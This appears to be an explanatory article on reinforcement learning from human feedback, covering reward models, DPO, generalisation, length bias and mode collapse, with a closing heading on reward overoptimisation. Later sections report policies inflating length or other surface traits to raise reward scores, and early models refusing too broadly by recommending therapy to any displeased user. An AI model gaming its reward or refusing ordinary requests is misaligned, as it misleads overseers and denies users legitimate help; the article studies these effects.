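# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: why it works for conversation and where it falls short for agents

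## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and how it began

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to produce outputs that people rate more highly. It suits goals that most people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used it to turn their language models into assistants.

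Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people choosing between two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply curtly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. A rater, someone the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, reads both and picks the warmer one. One such comparison changes almost nothing, but a developer with tens of thousands of them can train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Every user talks to the same adjusted chatbot, so the raters' choices affect the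 answers to millions of questions that no rater saw.

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The pretrained model holds a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, produces two sentences, one with Bush's name and one with the dates of his terms. This further training is usually called post-training.

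Its simplest form is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good replies to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those replies token by token, as it earlier predicted web pages. This is enough to teach the question-and-answer format, but it is a poor way to teach which mistakes matter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that such training does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the demonstration. It also trains the model to imitate weak demonstrations along with good ones. A comparison provides information that a demonstration lacks, because it marks one output as better than another.

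To train on comparisons, developers turned to reinforcement learning, an older branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Lambert introduces its vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the temperature of the room. The *actions* are switching the heater on and off. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and at the start it is close to random. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it is not. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the whole record of what the program did and observed along the way is a *trajectory*. Over many episodes the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

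r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

When a chatbot is being trained, the policy is the language model itself, the state is the prompt, and the action is the reply. The episode ends after one reply, so the sum above shrinks to one term, the score of that reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this a "bandit environment" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The term comes from slot machines, where each pull of the lever brings one payout and has no effect on the next. One can also count every token as a step, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the two descriptions as compatible. In practice the difference is small for chat. Stiennon and colleagues counted tokens as steps, but their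 reward applied only to the finished summary.

### The three stages

Most later work started from the method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model that follows written instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as raters.

Raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some submitted by customers and some written by the raters themselves. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

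The team next built the reward model, which gives any output a single score. For each of 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The team then took a fine-tuned language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a number, and trained it to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher number. They kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable.

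Only the last stage uses reinforcement learning. The policy generates a reply to one of 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score also includes a KL penalty, which lowers it as the policy moves away from the reference model, here the model as it stood after training on the demonstrations. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage, so it can score as many replies as the developer has computing power to generate.

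The second and third stages can repeat, with raters comparing outputs from the newest policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week on fresh comparisons. They had no separate demonstration stage, which is optional, and considered only the collection of feedback, the reward model and the reinforcement learning essential.

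### From simulated robots to chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback predates chatbots. Lambert traces it back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another and a program learned to predict the scores. The paper that most later work cites is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted a better way to specify goals. It is hard, for example, to write a formula over a robot's sensor readings that defines success at scrambling an egg, and an approximate formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. So they showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from less than an hour of the researchers'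 own comparisons, without a hand-written reward function.

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of expert play. An agent that explores at random produces clips so similar that a rater's choice between them conveys little. Training the agent to imitate experts first avoids this problem. Chatbot training also places its demonstration stage before preference training.

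Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They had raters choose the best of four continuations of a passage by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, judging them on either positive sentiment or vivid description. About 5,000 choices were enough for a training run of two million episodes, after which raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where even with 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

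Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries the next year, with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. Their models condensed Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens, and raters preferred the results to the summaries that the posts' authors had written. They noted that when a summariser makes up a fact, the mistake is fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems, on more important tasks, to be subtler and more dangerous.

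In 2022 researchers extended the method from single tasks to general assistance. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on customers' requests, from brainstorming to rewriting, and raters clearly preferred it to plain GPT-3. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had raters hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. Raters who were seeking help picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, which gave the team a separate set of comparisons about harm. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

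RLHF is now one of several post-training methods, and it is easy to confuse with the others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without first training a separate reward model. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this method for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Training with verifiable rewards does not use preferences. A program checks the output, for instance by running code against its tests, and the result is the reward.

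### Conversation and action

The method was first used to train systems that act, and later became famous through chatbots. Moving to conversation made the problem much simpler. In an Atari game, every move changes what the player faces next, whereas in the standard chatbot set-up, as Lambert notes, prompts come from a fixed collection and the reply doesn't affect which one follows.

Developers have since used language models as agents, a role similar to the game player's. An agent in this sense is a language model that takes actions through tools, usually over many steps, and sees the results. Each action is a tool call, a structured command that might run code, send a message or change a record in a database. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes training agents as a different mathematical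 problem from training on preferences. Training on preferences involves a single decision with all the information available, whereas an agent makes a sequence of decisions in a changing environment that it sees only in part.

For the question of what human ratings can teach, five features separate the two cases.

| Feature | Conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the episode | One reply, or a few turns | Many tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones |
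| How much the rater sees | The prompt and the entire reply | Often a closing report or a long log, with the files and systems behind it out of view |
| When consequences appear | After a person has read the reply and acted on it | During the episode, or long after the rating |
| Whether errors can be undone | The user can ignore the reply or ask again | A payment or a sent message may be final |
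| Who can judge success | Often any careful reader | Someone who can inspect the changed system, or a program that tests it |

The middle rows rest on a distinction from Zhang and colleagues' definitions. Text goes to a reader and leaves the environment unchanged, while a tool call either fetches information or alters the environment. This distinction is a little too clean, since a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply can hurt someone. But a person has to read the reply and take the pill first, which gives them a chance to notice the error. An agent with permission to change a prescription record can enter the wrong dose without anyone reading it first.

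Chat and action are also the ends of a scale, and most products fall somewhere between them. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers is still almost entirely conversation. The five features need not change together along the scale. A programming agent working on an isolated copy of some code may take hundreds of steps, yet its user can throw the copy away, and tests can check much of the result. An assistant that sends one email has a very short episode, but nobody can undo the outcome. A summary of a long book is only text, but a rater who has not read the book cannot judge whether it is accurate.

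## How human comparisons become a reward score

The policy learns from raters' choices only through a number that the reward model computes from the text of a prompt and a reply. To build a reward model, a developer first needs outputs for raters to compare. Stiennon and colleagues collected several summaries of each Reddit post from the current policy, the model before reinforcement learning, weaker baselines and the post's author. Bai and colleagues showed raters pairs of replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from two different ones.

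In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs. Because of this repetition, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. It fitted the particular replies in the data and predicted new choices less well. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the network had to process each reply only once.

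The reward model is a language model with a new last layer. The network computes a long list of numbers, h, from the text, and the original last layer converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The new layer is a single row of weights, w, initially set at random. It multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the results to give one number, r = w · h. The network keeps what the language model learned about text, but its scores are meaningless until it is trained on the human comparisons.

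### The Bradley-Terry model

Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the warm reply to the user who was panicking about a presentation scores 1.5 and the curt one 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will pick the warm reply 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

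Training adjusts the weights, both the new row and the network beneath it, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

A score gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if it favors the reply the rater chose and 2.13 if it favors the other. Each comparison changes the gap in proportion to 1 − P, so a confident mistake (P = 0.12) changes the scores about seven times as much as a confident success (P = 0.88). If raters compared the same two replies a hundred times and chose A in 73 of them, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. The score gap is therefore an estimate of the log odds that a rater picks one reply over the other.

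The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The score therefore has no natural zero, and the developer has to pick one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the raters' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the summaries written by the posts' authors. Raters only compare replies to the same prompt, so the loss would also stay the same if every reply to one prompt scored 3 points higher and every reply to another scored 5 points lower. This means a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1. For this reason, Bai and colleagues call the scores "not directly meaningful" and work with differences. They also give a conversion to Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a difference of one point in reward score equals about 174 Elo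 points.

### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply to a prompt a single score. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the choices of raters who prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity. Bai and colleagues found a milder conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, because a reply that gives a would-be bank robber good advice is helpful but harmful. Training on both kinds of comparison produced a usable score, but that score also reflects a judgement about how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

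The formula also treats a rater's choice of the lower-scoring reply as a random error, which is more likely when the two scores are close. Random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, become part of the score during training.

The formula also has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 60% of raters always favour the formal reply and 40% always favour the casual one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is log(60/40), about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every rater picked the formal reply six times in ten, so the scores cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater.

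The formula leaves out some of the information raters provide. Anthropic's interface let raters say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated finished models, their raters also graded each output from 1 to 7 and marked whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the order of the replies.

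Collecting more choices does not recover how strongly raters feel, because the Bradley-Terry score gap measures only how reliably people prefer one reply to another. Two replies might differ only by a typing error, and two others only in that one recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If every rater picks the better reply in each pair, the two sets of choices look identical and push the score gap up equally, even though the raters care far more about the dangerous dose.

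### How often raters agree

Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time. The agreement rates in the three projects are well above that but far below 100%.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
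| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | Raters with each other | 66.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' requests | Raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' requests | Raters who supplied no training data, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, open conversation | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

Differences in rater training probably explain part of the spread in agreement. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored agreement throughout. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, and checked samples of their writing instead of their choices. But even the researchers in the summary project, who had written the criteria, disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs, because some pairs are close in quality.

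Reward models are usually tested on whether they predict a rater's choice on pairs held back from training, so disagreement between raters limits their measured accuracy. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time. If all the pairs are equally hard, and each rater sides with the majority with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 and p is about 0.84. A perfect predictor of the majority would then match a single rater's choice 84% of the time. At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which also gives 73% agreement. The perfect predictor would then be right only 73% of the time. Real data lie between these extremes, so the highest achievable accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

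Reward model accuracy looks better when compared with that ceiling than with 100%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% by raters left out of training. The small drop means the models had learned mostly shared preferences and few personal quirks, at least within one pool of contractors. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling model size added about 1.8.

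A reward model can be more accurate than the individual raters whose choices it was trained on, because their random errors partly average out. In Bai and colleagues' data, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did.

Accuracy measures only whether the preferred reply gets the higher score. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap, so Bai and colleagues tested whether the gaps were right. They grouped held-out comparisons by score gap and compared the model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. A reward model trained only on helpfulness matched the prediction very closely, and one trained on helpfulness and harm together was slightly under-confident. Accuracy fell when both replies scored highly, which matters because training moves the policy towards such replies.

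### Scoring outputs that no rater saw

During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score replies that nobody has rated. It can do this because it computes the score from h, the network's internal summary of the text. Texts with similar summaries get similar scores, so a preference learned on one reply extends to others that resemble it.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on summaries of news articles, where it matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters matched each other. It also detected small changes in meaning. When the researchers took a good summary and swapped the roles of the people in it, the larger of two reward models scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. But when raters had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6%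 of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

A reward model can also score a false reply highly because it resembles good ones. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that researchers had written by hand, and found three on which it was confidently wrong. In the worst, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The first reply says "I don't know" and suggests a web search. The second is fluent and detailed and cites a government website, but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the second far higher. Its training data contained only replies written by models, so it probably included few polished, subtly false answers like this one.

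### Benchmarks for reward models

If raters' disagreement limits a test, one solution is to use questions with checkable answers. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected output. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A program checks some of the answers, for instance whether a reply to "Answer without the letter u" contains no u. A separate set of questions has several right answers. For example, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should give red and green nearly equal scores and put both well above any wrong answer.

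When the benchmark was published, the best reward model averaged 84.1% on it. The model scored 98.4% on detecting off-topic replies but 66.3% on precise instructions like the one about the letter u. The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language models as judges on it, excluding the questions with several right answers.

A reward model's benchmark score only partly predicts how useful it will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models on the first RewardBench, those with higher scores tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues first tested their own benchmark on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several replies (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picked replies well, with a correlation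 of 0.87. They then ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that the scores could be used to identify only the poor ones. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced policies of roughly equal quality.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did badly in this second experiment. They had been built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

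### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

The starting model also affects the scores, partly because the reward model inherits its skills. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model that is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times the size that were built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

It also passes on something closer to values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based reward model ranked "Love" highest and a Llama-based one "Freedom", although one developer had trained both on the same comparisons.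 The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (success, skill, capability) and *communion* (love, friends, relationships). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the difference concerns values and not just familiar words.

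The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models assign to those words before any reward training. To see whether comparisons would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two.

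This may happen because the loss changes scores only where they fail to predict raters' choices, and few raters choose between a reply about love and one about freedom. Where the comparisons provide no evidence, the scores stay near their starting values. The experiments used mostly one-word answers, and the controlled ones used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a real chatbot's replies is uncertain. But the experiments do show that two developers could buy the same data from the same raters and end up rewarding different things.

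### Reward models that write before they score

The reward models described so far map text directly to a number, whereas a generative reward model writes an assessment first. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) names "LLM-as-a-judge" as the most common kind, in which a developer prompts an ordinary language model to evaluate the replies. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one way to turn the written assessment into a number. The model ends its assessment with "A" or "B", and the log-probability of the token "A" is used as the score for reply A.

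Writing before scoring seems to help most when judging a reply requires working something out. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics, against 77.6% for the reward model with the best overall average. But it scored 80.5% at spotting off-topic replies, against 98.4% for the same reward model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, compared several kinds of reward model trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. They measured how well each model's ranking of replies matched the correct ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The ordinary reward model scored 0.67 and the purely generative one 0.59, so relying on a written assessment alone made the results worse. Their own design scored 0.71. It writes an assessment, then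 computes a Bradley-Terry-style score from the replies and the assessment together, and training reinforces the assessments that make that score more accurate. The gains came in mathematics, science and code, while the ordinary reward model still did better on safety, 0.93 to 0.85.

A written assessment supplies the reasons that a bare choice leaves out only if those reasons are right. Developers often train generative reward models by rewarding a correct final verdict. With two options, a model that writes nonsense will still pick the right one half the time, and training then reinforces the nonsense. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with critiques that human raters wrote to explain their choices. The critiques are used to train a second model, which lists the points that a sound assessment of a given pair should cover and checks which ones the reward model covered,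 missed or got wrong. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus for covering the points, while a wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the assessment. Li and colleagues report better results than with verdict-only training on all seven benchmarks. Human critiques are expensive, and only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons came with one.

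## How training on the score changes a model's general behaviour

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. But the scores are reliable only for text that resembles the replies raters compared, and an unrestricted policy soon moves away from such text. The usual objective therefore rewards high scores and charges the policy for differing from the reference model:

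maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's reply, r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over many replies written by the policy. The divergence is 0 when the models are identical.

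Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each reply's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model has only three possible replies to a prompt.

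| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New probability, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| New probability, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with β = 1 and to 1.59 with β = 0.5, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.30 and 1.06, respectively. Reply B has the same reward in both cases, but it gains probability under the heavier KL penalty (β = 1) and loses some under the lighter one (β = 0.5) because reply C takes more of the total. With no penalty, the best policy would always give reply C.

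The ideal solution only reweights replies that the reference model could already write. It multiplies each reply's probability under that model by a factor, so a reply with probability 0 stays at 0. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that no reply the reference model allows drops to exactly 0. The reweighting can still be drastic. With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points in score multiplies a reply's odds against another by more than a million.

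### One step of training

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real chatbot, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. Developers instead move towards it in small steps, usually with a policy-gradient method. Lambert describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook. The reward model scores a reply, and a frozen copy of the reference model computes the probability of the same text, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. The algorithm subtracts this penalty from the score, then subtracts the result expected for this prompt. The remainder is the *advantage*, which is positive if the reply did better than usual. Finally, the algorithm calculates which small change to the weights would make the reply more probable and moves them in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative. The size of the change is proportional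 to the size of the advantage.

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected result and how they keep the steps small. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses another large network to make the estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead compares several replies to the same prompt.

The KL penalty is sometimes so small that it hardly matters. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. They suspected that they could have left it out. Ouyang and colleagues found that their policy got worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β lowered the reward and didn't fully restore performance on those tests. Mixing in some ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text worked better.

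### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, the logarithm of new over old probability is −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These numbers are 1 apart, exactly like the rewards. Someone who knew only the probabilities before and after training could therefore recover the rewards, apart from a constant. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels, and the troublesome Z(x) goes with it. This leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

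loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen reply − log-ratio of rejected reply])

where "log-ratio" means log(π / π_ref) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss.

Each DPO update makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is largest for pairs that the policy's implied scores rank wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue. It also takes less compute, since the policy doesn't have to write new replies during training. But the policy learns only from the pairs in the data set, whereas a reward model can score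 new replies that the policy writes as it trains.

### From rated prompts to general habits

InstructGPT's raters saw a limited set of prompts, but the training changed its replies to prompts of every kind. One reason is that the same weights produce every reply, so an update that favours the warm answer to the user who was panicking about a presentation also slightly changes the answer to someone nervous about a driving test. The other reason is that some traits, namely tone, length, hedging, layout and readiness to refuse, appear in nearly every reply. The right facts differ from prompt to prompt, so updates about facts change the weights in many different directions. But if raters consistently prefer the same tone or length across thousands of prompts, the small updates add up.

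The habit of following instructions spread to kinds of requests that were rare in the training data. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' data was in English, and very little involved code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more story assignments. InstructGPT also answered a question about what a list in a short program was for, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. The same habit of following instructions made InstructGPT's output much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for toxic text.

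Bai and colleagues tested whether training on conversations affected coding ability. The comparisons contained almost no code, and probably few of their raters knew much about programming. Even so, the usual training on conversations improved their larger code models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, but made the smaller ones worse. The gains were modest, and a well-designed prompt helped the largest model slightly more than the training.

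An instruction to raters can become a habit of the model, such as hedging. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedges partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

Refusal can also generalise too far. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Raters had picked the *more* harmful reply in each pair, so the data showed what to avoid but almost nothing about how to handle a sensitive request well. A stock refusal was easy to learn and enough for a high score. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help. This kind of training teaches a model to write refusals, which may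 not stop it from making harmful tool calls.

Habits learned in training do not carry over to every new prompt. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the small number of training prompts with false premises. Consistent with this, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. Four times the data halves the guaranteed upper limit on the gap. But the proof assumes a simple linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features well enough.

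Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input than models trained only on demonstrations, but gave less varied outputs. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same two tendencies. It adds that a pretrained model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, and that RLHF can weaken this match by shifting probability towards the most likely answers.

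### Longer replies

Length is the best-documented trait that a policy learns because it correlates with quality. Raters often prefer the longer of two replies, often with good reason, since it may contain more information. The reward model can then learn to reward length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies that find this bias in reward models from the first language-model work to the present. Layout can have a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures bias towards more paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks.

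*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, with ordinary GRPO, and its average reply on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward to discourage needless length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, with replies averaging 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO scored no higher than this version, so most of the extra text was padding.

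Removing length bias from the reward model is hard because length carries some real information about which reply raters want. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and score. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its errors on prompts where raters wanted the longer reply. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others, so a policy that can no longer gain by writing more may raise its score through some other surface trait.

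### Fewer distinct answers

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective of maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards few outputs, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure rather than removing it. If ten jokes are equally good, a policy that always tells the same one earns as much reward as a policy that tells all ten.

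Raters add to the pressure. Given two equally correct replies, they tend to favour the one that a pretrained model finds more likely, according to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises. This is *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text. The exact solution shows what it does. Suppose three replies are equally good, but raters' taste for the familiar adds α · log π_ref(y | x) to each reply's score. Then

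π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

When α = β, this squares the old probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, even though the three replies are equally good. More comparisons would not help, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' taste.

The narrowing can be severe. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports work by Liu, who sampled answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions, all the sampled answers meant the same thing. DPO reduced the variety that fine-tuning on demonstrations had preserved. Agreement may be no loss on a factual question, but the narrowing also occurs on tasks that require variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from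 Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even spread over several options, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. On some prompts, that option was so much more probable than the others that no randomness setting available to users could even out the choices.

Much of the variety survives in the model, though, and users can recover it. One technique is *verbalised sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and then picking one at random according to the stated probabilities.

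Preference training is not the only source of sameness in models' outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and men named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, on some data sets, some models' answers are more varied than the human answers they should resemble.

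### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

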